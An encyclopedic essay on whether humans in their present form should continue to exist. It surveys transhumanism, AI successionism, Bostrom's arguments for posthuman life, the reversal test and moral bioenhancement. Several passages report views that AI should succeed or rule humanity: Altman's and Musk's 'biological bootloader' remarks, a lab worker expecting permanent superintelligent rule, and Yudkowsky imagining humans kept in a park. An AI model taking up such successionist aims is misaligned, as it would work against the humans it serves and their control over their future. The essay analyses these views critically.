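# Should human beings in their present form continue to exist?

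## What the question asks and where it came from

Whether human beings should continue to exist in their present form is an ethical question about two possible futures. People may one day change themselves so much that they are no longer human in any ordinary sense, or artificial minds may replace humanity. "Present form" means roughly the bodies, lifespans, minds and emotions that *Homo sapiens* has now. Some philosophers, scientists and technologists would welcome one of these futures because they think human beings fall short in health, intelligence, happiness or morals and that something better could follow. Their opponents think the human species has a value that better successors could not replace.

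In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat put a version of the question to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an influential technology investor. Douthat had just said that a number of people deep in artificial intelligence hope to create a successor species or to merge mind and machine, and he suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reprints the exchange. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it twice, and then objected that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked outright whether the human race should survive, Thiel answered "Yes", and added that he would also like us to "radically solve these problems", of which death turned out to be the main one.

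In his next remarks, which Émile Torres (2025) quotes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Thiel asked for much more than survival. He thought changing one's sex was too small an ambition and wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. But he would rather keep his body than have a computer program simulate him.

Heer concluded that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. The transcript also fits a less dramatic reading, in which Thiel meant both halves of his answer. A person can want humanity to survive without wanting its present form to survive. English has survived since the eighth century, though nobody now grows up speaking the English of *Beowulf*, and it would be odd to accuse the people who changed it of wanting it to die. Perhaps humanity could not survive so large a change as English did, but hoping that it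 will is different from secretly hoping for everyone to die.

### What "extinction" covers

The word "extinction" obscures this difference because it can refer to at least three futures without ordinary human beings. Humans might die out and leave no successors. Artificial beings that humans made might replace them. Or humans might alter themselves and their children over generations until everyone alive is posthuman, which could happen without anyone dying early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, whether healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion, far above what any present human can reach. Alongside these futures, people often discuss one that is not extinction, in which ordinary humans continue to live with posthumans or artificial minds.

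Specialists have tried to clarify this by defining kinds of extinction, but they don't all use the terms the same way. In Salon (2023), Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of transhumanism, used "terminal extinction" to mean that our species disappears for good, "final extinction" to mean that it disappears and leaves no successors, and "normative extinction" to mean that it leaves successors who lack some attribute or capacity that matters. But in a discussion under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal extinction" already implies that there are no successors, and "phyletic extinction" covers the case in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. The claim that philosophers think terminal extinction would be bad therefore means different things depending on which definition they had in mind.

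The meaning of "humanity" is also unsettled. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on how philosophers use the word when they discuss extinction, finds no clear agreement on what it means. Torres thinks some of the confusion is deliberate. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres complains that transhumanists and longtermists count our posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so that *Homo sapiens* could vanish without this counting as "human extinction". Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, because most of the lives that could ever be lived would be in that future. Torres's main example is Toby Ord, an Oxford longtermist who treats preventing extinction as one of the great tasks of our time in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord also writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

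Torres calls this sneaky. That seems unfair to Ord, who states the point openly in a book for general readers. The practical complaint is harder to dismiss, since two people can campaign together against human extinction while one of them would accept a world without *Homo sapiens*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI scenarios, draws the same distinction without taking sides. It separates the end of a biological species from the loss of humanity's future potential, and it classes the first as an existential catastrophe only on the assumption that it would cause the second. People who want posthuman or artificial successors reject that assumption.

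### Four views

A successor is any being, whether descended from humans or built by them, that would take humanity's place. The transformation view holds that humans should change into posthumans, so that our own line continues in another form. Many transhumanists, who think people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human capacities and that this would be good, hold some version of it. The replacement view holds that humans should give way to artificial beings that people build and that do not descend from us. In recent debate, this view is often called AI successionism. The preservation view holds that human beings much as they now are should go on existing, even if better successors are possible. The coexistence view holds that posthumans or artificial minds may come to exist, but that ordinary humans should keep a lasting place beside them.

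These positions overlap. A transhumanist who wants enhancement only for volunteers, and expects many people to decline it, favours coexistence, at least for a while. A defender of the preservation view might accept living alongside posthumans if ordinary humans were safe from them.

The transformation and replacement views look similar but often conflict. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the new label "AI successionism" draws attention to one small camp and away from a larger one, whose members reject AI successionism because they want the successors to be transformed versions of human beings. Torres uses "replacement view" for any view that posthumans of any kind should replace our species. This usage shows what the camps share, but it obscures whether any human now alive could become one of the successors, which both camps care about a great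 deal.

Mind uploading falls between the two. It means copying the structure of a brain into software so that the mind runs on a computer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) describes how this might work. Researchers would first scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. They would then reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron. Finally, they would run the result on a powerful computer, and the mind could inhabit a robot body or a virtual world. Nobody can yet do this to a human brain. If the person survives the procedure, uploading is a radical transformation. If it only produces a copy, a world of uploads is one in which software has replaced us. Transhumanists disagree about which description is right.

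Some people want humanity to have no successors of any kind. They include antinatalists, such as the philosopher David Benatar, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity’s End* quotes Benatar looking forward to a world without people, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the movement to 1991. They object to human beings in any form, so the choice between the present form and a better one matters little to them.

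### Four questions inside "should"

Two people can agree on which future they are discussing and still misunderstand each other, because "should" covers several questions with different answers.

One question is whether the change would be good for those who undergo it. This concerns the interests of particular people, and Thiel seems to have had it in mind, since he would like not to die. It applies much better to the transformation view than to the replacement view, because a machine built from scratch undergoes no change and the humans it replaces do not turn into anything.

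Whether the world would be better is a separate question. The usual measure is impartial value, which is how good an outcome is when no one's attachments, including attachment to their own species, get extra weight. By this measure, the world could improve even if everyone now alive became worse off, as long as enough happy new people came into existence. Conversely, each person can have a reason to choose a change that leaves the world no better. Suppose a treatment makes people taller, and height helps only because others are shorter. Each person has a reason to take it, but once everyone has, they have all paid for no advantage.

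The next question is whether replacing humanity would be permissible, since an act may improve the world and still be wrong. Most people would say that a government would wrong its citizens by secretly sterilising them to make room for happier beings, even if those beings turned out to be as happy as promised. Defenders of the replacement view therefore need to show both that the successors would live better lives and that there is an acceptable way to replace us.

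The final issue is who may choose. A woman who alters her own brain may want the same result as a company that settles the future of eight billion people, but she has a kind of authority over her brain that the company lacks over everyone else's. The issue is harder with children and later generations, who would live with the choice but cannot take part in it.

Two more terms recur in these disputes. Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests count morally for its own sake. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species, and people who use the word as an accusation intend the analogy with racism. Someone who favours humans over machines because machines may feel nothing is not a speciesist, though he may be mistaken about machines. The accusation is aimed at people who would favour humans even if machines felt just as much.

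### From Bernal to the AI laboratories

Scientists were arguing about changing human beings long before anyone could do it. Bostrom begins his account of the twentieth century with the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who in his essay *Daedalus* (1923) looked forward to taller, healthier and cleverer people and to babies grown in artificial wombs. The Cambridge crystallographer J. D. Bernal went much further in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He imagined future humans who shed most of their bodies, because organic tissue is a handicap in space. They would live on as small mental units, in constant contact with one another and with distant sense organs. Minds that communicated so closely might lose the sense of being separate selves.

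Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of occurring. He expected only a class of scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, to change. The rest would be comfortable enough to let them, and would notice what had happened only when it was too late to stop it. The altered beings might then find it necessary to reduce the numbers of the others, or they might move into space and leave the earth to the old mankind as a "human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants would not know they were in one. Bernal saw that this could be described in two ways. One could say that a new species had left humanity behind, or that humanity as a whole had changed, so long as one meant "the humanity that counts", which excludes everyone who had stayed the same.

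Transhumanism got its name mainly from the biologist Julian Huxley. Bostrom's history dates Huxley's first use of the word to 1927, but *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) corrects this to a 1951 lecture and notes that the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall used the word in 1940. Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* (1957) proposes fairly mild methods: more beautiful towns, better education, techniques of spiritual development and a policy to slow population growth. Huxley sums up the idea as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A few lines later, however, he predicts an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man. Peking man belonged to another species, so this prediction is hard to reconcile with "man remaining man".

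Organised transhumanism came later and from California. Max More and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, "extropy" being their opposite of entropy. According to Bostrom, More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The extropians stood for boundless expansion and self-transformation, at first with a strong libertarian flavour, and their email list introduced many people to the subject. In 1998 Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association, in part to make the whole thing academically respectable. (Bostrom is hardly a neutral historian here, but he does admit that critics had found the earlier gatherings cultish.)

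The Oxford longtermists, including Bostrom and Ord, gave a moral argument for the extropian hope. They argued that if most of the lives that matter are in the future, a species that survives but never improves may lose nearly everything that was at stake. Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks, as The Atlantic describes it, includes futures in which humanity survives but achieves only a tiny part of what it could have, so staying as we are forever could count as a catastrophe.

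Meanwhile, the development of computers made the replacement of humans more plausible. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every domain. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good explained why one might arrive suddenly. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. By 1989 the roboticist Hans Moravec was cheerfully recommending that humans help machines replace them. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The human era had not ended by 2023, but by then several well-funded companies were trying to build superintelligence.

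That changed the debate. The futures Bernal and Huxley imagined required long periods of biological change and education, and at least the acquiescence of the people living through them. A few companies could build a superintelligence without the rest of the world changing or agreeing to it. The same machines might also bring the older, biological prospect closer. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written, in a passage Torres quotes, that a century of medical progress in a few years might let people raise human intelligence or radically modify human biology.

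Heads of AI companies now talk publicly about the succession, though not always consistently. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that we would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought we could either merge with the machines or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade out. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.) The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports that by May 2026 Altman was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people and "not entities to replace them". In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement, although he didn't say in the post what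 would happen to the bootloader.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity has gained momentum in recent years. Resignation may be as common as enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He expected a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule human beings permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence from arriving, and he was more afraid that everyone might die. Ordinary humans would survive in the future he described, which makes it closer to Bernal's zoo than to Huxley. He was predicting this future, and had apparently stopped asking whether it should happen.

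## The argument that posthuman lives would be better

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom 2008) bases its case for the transformation view on the interests of the people who would change. It focuses on three capacities: healthspan, cognition and emotion. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory and reasoning, as well as the ability to appreciate music, humour, eroticism or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people. Someone who greatly exceeds present human limits in just one of these capacities counts as posthuman, so a woman who kept the body of a thirty-year-old for three centuries would qualify even if her cognitive and emotional capacities were ordinary.

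Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman modes of being would be very good, where a mode of being is a set of capacities and other general features of a life. He also argues that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman in some way. Neither claim implies that posthuman lives in general would be good, and he expects that some possible ones would be wretched, as some human lives are. To reject the first claim, one would have to hold that no life with capacities beyond the present human maximum could be very good, which seems hard to justify. But because the claims are so modest, they leave open whether the posthumans who actually came to exist would have good lives.

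Opponents can raise five kinds of objection. They can say that posthumans are impossible, that making them would be too risky or costly, or that they would be bad for society, for instance by bringing new inequality and conflict. They can also say that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that we could not benefit by coming to live them, however good they were. Bostrom answers only the last two. He also assumes that posthumans would live among their equals in a society adapted to them, and that they would have acquired their capacities by decent means. Someone could therefore accept the whole paper and still oppose every enhancement programme that a real government proposed.

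### From a cured knee to a 170th birthday

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine changing slowly. At first your health improves, your skin looks younger and a minor knee ailment clears up. You begin to understand difficult material and remember names when you need them, and your friends say you are more fun. You feel more warmly towards the people you love, but you can still get angry when anger is justified. You also stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football, take up the saxophone and get more out of Proust, though a football fan may not see this as an improvement. These changes are all still within the normal human range.

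By your 170th birthday you have left it. You feel stronger than ever, and you speak a language descended from English in which you can share thoughts that ordinary humans cannot have. You have invented new art forms, and you listen to music that surpasses Mozart as much as Mozart surpasses bad Muzak. You still help people in trouble, and you belong to a large organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals. A companion piece, Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), is a letter from one of the reader's possible future selves, who promises that the change can be as gradual as growing up.

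Each step in the story is hard to refuse. Nobody wants to keep the bad knee, and each later improvement looks like more of what you have just accepted. But your standards may change along the way. At 170 you would judge your life by the tastes that the process had given you, and people who had been made to delight in counting gravel would approve of the process that changed them too. The story avoids this problem only where the later person enjoys things that the earlier one already valued, such as health, friends and music. It also requires the person at the birthday party to be the same person who had the bad knee, which is disputed.

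### What people already want

Bostrom thinks most people are closer to agreeing with him than they admit. They buy cars with airbags, demand higher pay for dangerous work and support medical research, which suggests that they want more healthy life. Yet when asked how long they would like to live, many name an age between 85 and 90. He attributes this partly to fear of decrepitude and partly to how people interpret the question.

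Bostrom's evidence for the second explanation is a 2005 poll by ABC News and *USA Today*. It asked people how long they would like to live, given what they expected old age to be like, and only 27% said 100 or more. Later it asked them to imagine that they could reach 100 or more, but only by watching their diet, exercising, not smoking, and avoiding alcohol and stress. This time 64% thought it would be worth it. So at least 37% of the sample gave conflicting answers, since they thought the regime worthwhile but had not said they wanted to live to 100. Bostrom suspects that the first question felt like a game, in which people like to show that they have come to terms with death, while the second felt more like a real choice.

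He may be right, but the questions differ in other ways. The second described a century of exercise without cigarettes, which sounds like a healthy one, whereas people answering the first were told to go by their own expectations of old age. Some respondents to the second may only have been endorsing a sensible diet. Neither question mentioned living to 170 or perfect health. The poll does show that people's stated wishes about lifespan are unstable, which is a good reason not to treat the 27% figure as a considered rejection of long life or the 64% figure as a considered endorsement.

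Old people are better judges than the young of whether more life in old age is worth having. Bostrom cites a study that asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up for excellent health. 40.8% would give up none, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who answered on the patients' behalf had expected them to give up considerably more. Bostrom compares young people who think ninety years would be plenty with able-bodied people who say they would rather die than be paraplegic, although most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

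Bostrom argues that if healthy people of ninety nearly always want another year, and would still want one at a hundred, more healthy life does not stop being good for them at any obvious age. He concedes in a note that an irrational fear of death might distort the judgement of people who are close to it. Wanting one more year at every age is also not quite the same as wanting to live for a thousand years. In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom wondered what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive, and allowed that they might have grown rigid and grumpy.

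The evidence on cognition is thinner. Bostrom's impression, which he admits rests on anecdote, is that gifted people are at least as eager as others to improve their gifts, so extra ability does not seem to lose its value as extra money does for a millionaire. He argues that it would be strange if every gain in musical ability were worth having up to the level of the best living musician, but none beyond it. He also recognises that people who love music practise more and so become good at it. Their eagerness may therefore explain their ability and be weak evidence of what the ability is worth.

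Emotional enhancement is harder to define. Curing suicidal depression clearly counts, but beyond treating illness, people disagree about which temperaments are better. Bostrom suggests that there may be valuable feelings our brains cannot produce, just as a young child cannot yet feel romantic love.

He also appeals to the number of possible lives. Suppose a tribe has always lived in a deep, narrow valley, and a sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and the sea. The tribe could reasonably expect to find great riches there. Similarly, posthumans could live in so many more ways than we can that it would be surprising if all the best ways were human. But the tribe could just as reasonably expect swamps and tigers. A much larger range of possible lives probably includes some better than any human life and some far worse. This supports the first thesis but does little to help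 the tribe decide whether to leave the valley.

A person could envy posthuman lives and still have reasons not to want one. Bostrom imagines a Mr Bloggs whose deepest commitment is to his wife, who wants above all for him not to become posthuman. Bostrom grants that the change might be bad for Mr Bloggs on balance, but he points out that few people have made such commitments, and that most projects would go better with a longer life and a sharper mind.

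A more general objection compares people with plants. Becoming a rhododendron would not be good for a clover, because what is good for a clover is to flourish as a clover. Bostrom replies that a person, unlike a plant, cares about things, and may care about becoming something else. She has a reason to sleep now because humans need sleep, but that gives her no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need. This reply seems right, but it will not persuade someone who values being human for its own sake, as many defenders of the preservation view do.

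### The reversal test

Many people would welcome a better memory but expect a general increase in human intelligence to end badly. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that much of this opposition comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. Economists found signs of this bias in a study where Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% preferred to keep their service, and only 5.8% preferred the first group's more reliable one.

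The reversal test is a way to check for this bias in ethics. Suppose someone thinks raising a certain trait would have bad consequences overall. If she thinks lowering it would also be bad, her views imply that the trait is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few of a trait's possible levels are local optima, so she needs a reason to think the present one is. If she cannot give one, we should suspect she prefers the present level because it is the present one.

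Lifespan is a good example. In *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, and it briefly wondered whether people should undo some of the past century's gains. The council then said that it did not want shorter lives, but did not regard the present average as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should explain why. If seventy healthy years are better than sixty, there may be a reason why eighty would be worse than seventy, but the fact that people usually live to about seventy is not such a reason.

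A critic might answer that evolution has already found the best level of each trait. This argument is strong for the ratio of heart size to body size, since natural selection would have weeded out a bad ratio, but Bostrom and Ord think it is weak for intelligence. Larger brains once used up scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Modern life also requires reading, arithmetic and long concentration, which life on the savanna did not. Evolution may never have produced some useful designs, and it favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they make life better. It may not have given us the best lifespan either, since a long and happy retirement adds few descendants.

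Another reply is that even if posthuman lives would be better, the improvement may not justify the disruption of getting there. Bostrom and Ord accept this objection to making everyone four inches taller, which would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles and bring no obvious benefit. They think the disruption of adjusting to greater intelligence would be small, since schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and that the benefits would be permanent. Longer life is harder for them to defend, because pensions, promotions and the removal of dictators all depend to some extent on people dying at roughly the usual age, and the resulting problems would not go away after a period of adjustment.

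The critic can also appeal to risk, because nobody knows what a more intelligent population would do. Bostrom and Ord answer that unexpected consequences can be good as well as bad. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. They add that greater intelligence might protect us against pandemics and dangers we have not yet thought of. However, *Australopithecus* is extinct, so the benefits in their example went to a later species.

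Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to address all these replies at once. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will give everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and it seems obvious that people should use it. Many years later the poison begins to clear, and if nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. It would be absurd to pour more poison into the water to prevent this. But if people let the water clear, they accept a world in which enhanced people drink clean water, along with whatever risks and adjustments come with it. We could have such a world now by using the therapy without waiting for a poison.

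This argument is clever, but it depends on the therapy being permanent. If the therapy were a daily pill, many people would simply stop taking it when the water cleared, much as Bostrom and Ord allow that people might stop taking growth hormone once a threat to their height had passed. Bostrom and Ord could reply that these people were giving up a benefit, and perhaps they would be. But the critic would then be arguing only about how large the benefit is, and would no longer have to defend poisoning a reservoir.

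A more serious limit, which Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote, is that the test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. The test makes it hard to deny that people would be better off a little cleverer or longer-lived. To justify becoming posthuman, one would have to apply it many times, asking at each new level whether the next step was still worth taking. The answer might be yes every time, or it might become no well before people lived to 170. Bostrom and Ord also limit the test to consequences, so it does not address the view that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with better ones.

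### Abolishing suffering

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, argues in his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including other animals. Suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it, and much of it arises because brains did not evolve to make their owners happy. Better circumstances have a limited effect, because people adapt and return towards their usual mood. A lasting cure would therefore have to change the brain, and eventually the genes that build it. Bostrom similarly notes that billions of people pursue happiness and that nothing they have tried has proved very effective.

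The obvious objection is that suffering is useful. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves without noticing, and some die young as a result. Pearce answers that a creature needs to feel the difference between better and worse, but the worse state need not be unpleasant. Bostrom cites him for the suggestion that "gradients of pleasure" might serve the same function as our scale from pain to pleasure. Touching a hot stove would sharply reduce such a creature's pleasure without causing pain, and the drop would make it pull its hand away.

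Nobody knows whether a drop from bliss to mild contentment would make someone pull a hand away from a flame as fast as agony does. Grief is a harder case than burns. If a man's daughter died and he felt only somewhat less blissful than usual, many people would think that part of loving her was missing, even if he still did everything a loving father should. Pearce could reply that they have confused love with the pain that happens to accompany it in humans. But it is far from clear that love is possible without that pain. The future self in *Letter from Utopia* seems more cautious than Pearce's programme, and warns that "All emotions have a function" and that readers should go easy on redesigning them until they have the wisdom to do it well.

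Pearce's argument also has wider implications than Bostrom's. A contented person can decline the life described in the story of the 170th birthday, because it offers her something extra. If Pearce is right, an ordinary human life contains something bad that we ought to remove when we can, and that would be a reason to change future children even if every adult preferred to stay as they were.

### When there is nothing left to fix

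People with longer lives and greater intelligence would still need something to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that we develop superintelligence safely and use it well, so that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He compares people in this position to a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure without having thought about what to do with it.

In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as "shallow redundancy", which a good culture of leisure could handle. "Deep redundancy" is worse because leisure activities would lose their purpose too. There would be no point in exercising if tiny robots could condition your muscles while you slept, or in studying if a machine could edit the knowledge into your brain. Even raising children might become an indulgence, and The Independent quotes Bostrom's thought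 that parents who insisted on doing some of it themselves might be slightly harming the child.

Even so, Bostrom is fairly hopeful, but several of his answers depend on changing people. They could feel far more intense pleasure, or acquire the critical powers to appreciate art that nobody can now understand. Unmodified people would have to rely on his humbler suggestions, many of which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* discusses. Bostrom thinks your 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century before, though you would need some modification to live that long. Sport might survive, since climbers can already take a helicopter up a mountain and do not count it as climbing. People could also give one another purposes. If Anna vowed to be miserable unless Ben climbed Everest, his climb would make a real difference to her. And some things lose their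 point if a machine does them for you, such as fasting on Yom Kippur or honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her.

*Book Review* describes the arranged purposes as gimmicky and expresses doubts about the sport. If a computer could work out from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift, few people would bother to watch you lift it. The reviewer prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones without the helpful machines, where a climber who falls really dies. Such zones would raise the hard question of whether to rescue someone in a crevasse who shouts that they have changed their mind. Life there would also be more like ours than life anywhere else in utopia.

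Hammerton worries that a solved world would leave us nothing of value to produce, which a meaningful life requires on a theory that Thaddeus Metz defends. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good things that exist. Hammerton finds this view plausible but objects that Bostrom neither defends it against its rivals nor explains how to weigh great pleasure against a loss of meaning.

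Unmodified people might still find a purpose, since family, friends, games and rituals would remain available to them. Most people today do not transform society, as *Book Review* points out, and their lives are not usually considered pointless. Becoming posthuman would give people more to enjoy, but it would not make them any more necessary, because a superintelligence could outdo posthumans too.

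### "Too sad in some ways"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is best known for warning that AI may kill everyone, has asked this report's question almost word for word. Torres reports him asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, though the words "to keep around" are Torres's own. The quoted words come from a question-and-answer session in early 2023, shortly after Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*. LessWrong's *Transcript* of the session gives the context.

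One of the hosts asked Yudkowsky to imagine that in a hundred years humanity was alive and coexisting with superintelligence, and to say how that might have happened. Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence". He predicted that if there were any humans, it would be because people had solved the problem of giving superintelligences the right goals, and the superintelligences were being nice to them. He doubted whether it would be ethical to have human children when people could have transhuman children instead, and compared that choice, in cruder words, to deliberately having a disabled child. But he saw a case for letting people who already existed choose eternal youth without brain upgrades.

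According to the *Transcript*, he asked only then whether humans in their present form should be around and whether we are too sad in some ways. He added, laughing, that he had friends who disagreed with him very much about this. He then described a happy future with "beings of light having lots of fun" in a computer powered by the Sun. He said there would perhaps be enough sentiment left to clear the humans off the Earth and keep it as a park.

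Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes most of this passage but leaves out the friends who disagree, which makes Yudkowsky sound more settled than he was. The omission does not change much, because the article also quotes stronger evidence of his view. He said that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun. He insisted that we do not face this choice, but his willingness to make the sacrifice means that he does not think the survival of present humans matters more than everything else.

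Bostrom's arguments give people a reason to become posthuman themselves, but they do not show that those who would rather stay human should be replaced. Similarly, a good treatment for deafness would benefit many deaf people without showing that there should be no deaf people. When Bostrom calls one life better than another, he means that it goes better for the person who lives it, and he assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status. He also says that the society he imagines need not contain only posthumans. His abstract for *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) describes transhumanists as wanting individuals to have broad discretion over which enhancements they use, and that discretion would mean little if nobody could refuse. Even Torres accepts that one can in theory want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace us, but thinks it wildly implausible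 that the two groups would coexist for long.

The argument about children comes closest to showing that, if posthuman lives would be better, human beings in their present form should not continue to exist. Bostrom and Ord mention the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents have an obligation to select the best children they can. If this obligation covered enhancement and every parent met it, no more ordinary humans would be born, and the present form would disappear when the last people who had refused enhancement died. But parents who ignored the obligation could still have a child whose life was well worth living, and it would be very strange to tell that child that people like her should no longer exist because her parents could have had a happier child.

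## The argument that present humans cannot cope with the technology they make

A person can be content with human life and still think that human nature has to change, because even contented people can build weapons. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend this view in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), arguing that it is not safe for beings like us to have the technology we now have.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that our moral psychology evolved in small groups, where caring about relatives, neighbours and the near future was an advantage. They add that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, and that technology lets ever fewer people do ever greater harm. The worst case, which they call Ultimate Harm, is an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever. They think moral education is probably too slow to prevent it, so they conclude that we should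 look for drugs or genetic methods that make people morally better, an approach they call moral bioenhancement.

Bostrom and Ord hoped that greater intelligence would help protect us against pandemics, but Persson and Savulescu worry that it would also help anyone who wanted to start one. Their own proposal is fairly modest in one respect, since they mainly want to make most people as altruistic and fair as the best people already are. A world of such people would be very unusual, but they would still be human, not posthuman in Bostrom's sense.

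### Testing the premises

The claim about small groups is plausible, though some of the best-known evidence for it is shaky. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave more money to help one named girl than to help millions of people described in statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no such effect. Still, hardly anyone feels a thousand deaths as a thousand times worse than one, or feels very guilty about harm they cause jointly with a billion other drivers.

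It is less clear that biology has to change. People kept slaves for thousands of years and then abolished slavery without any change in their evolved psychology. The Soviet Union and the United States both helped to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Persson and Savulescu can answer that such moral progress may take centuries, while the weapons arrived within decades. Their case then depends on moral bioenhancement being faster, which is doubtful if it works through genes, because a child born with better genes tomorrow would need several decades to reach high office.

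Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that harming people is easier than helping them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people today, they point out, but few of us will ever have the chance to save as many. John Harris, a philosopher who defends enhancement in general but not the kind they propose, doubts that harming is always easier. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone before vaccination ended it, so one country doctor's discovery eventually saved far more people than most murderers could kill. But eradication took nearly two centuries and a great many vaccinators, whereas one person could release a virus. Extinction would also prevent all later benefits. Harming therefore seems to be easier than helping in the cases that matter most.

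The historical evidence that ever fewer people can do ever greater harm is mixed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and a wish to bring on the apocalypse. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground two years later killed more than a dozen people. Killing large numbers of people was evidently still hard for a rich and determined group in the 1990s, though it may well be getting easier.

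Suppose a million people could each start a pandemic that ended civilisation. If each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Even a treatment that made every one of them ten times less likely to do it would leave a yearly chance of about 9.5%, which adds up to about 63% over ten years. Restricting the means to a thousand people, without treating anyone, would cut the yearly chance to about 0.1%.

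The more harm a single person can do, the less it helps to improve people's morals on average. Moral bioenhancement is better suited to climate change than to terrorism, because a small improvement in many millions of voters might change what governments do. To prevent terrorism, it would have to reach the people least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu recognized this problem in a 2008 article and argued that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, like fluoride in the water.

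*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that even compulsory treatment would reduce the threat from some malicious people but increase it from others. For example, someone who believes on moral grounds that the world would be better without human beings already has plenty of moral motivation, and giving him more could make him more dangerous.

### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection to moral enhancement, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), is that there is no virtue in doing what one could not have failed to do. He draws on *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man able to stand but free to fall. Harris also thinks sympathy is a poor substitute for judgement. A racist, for example, may have plenty of sympathy for his own group but need better beliefs.

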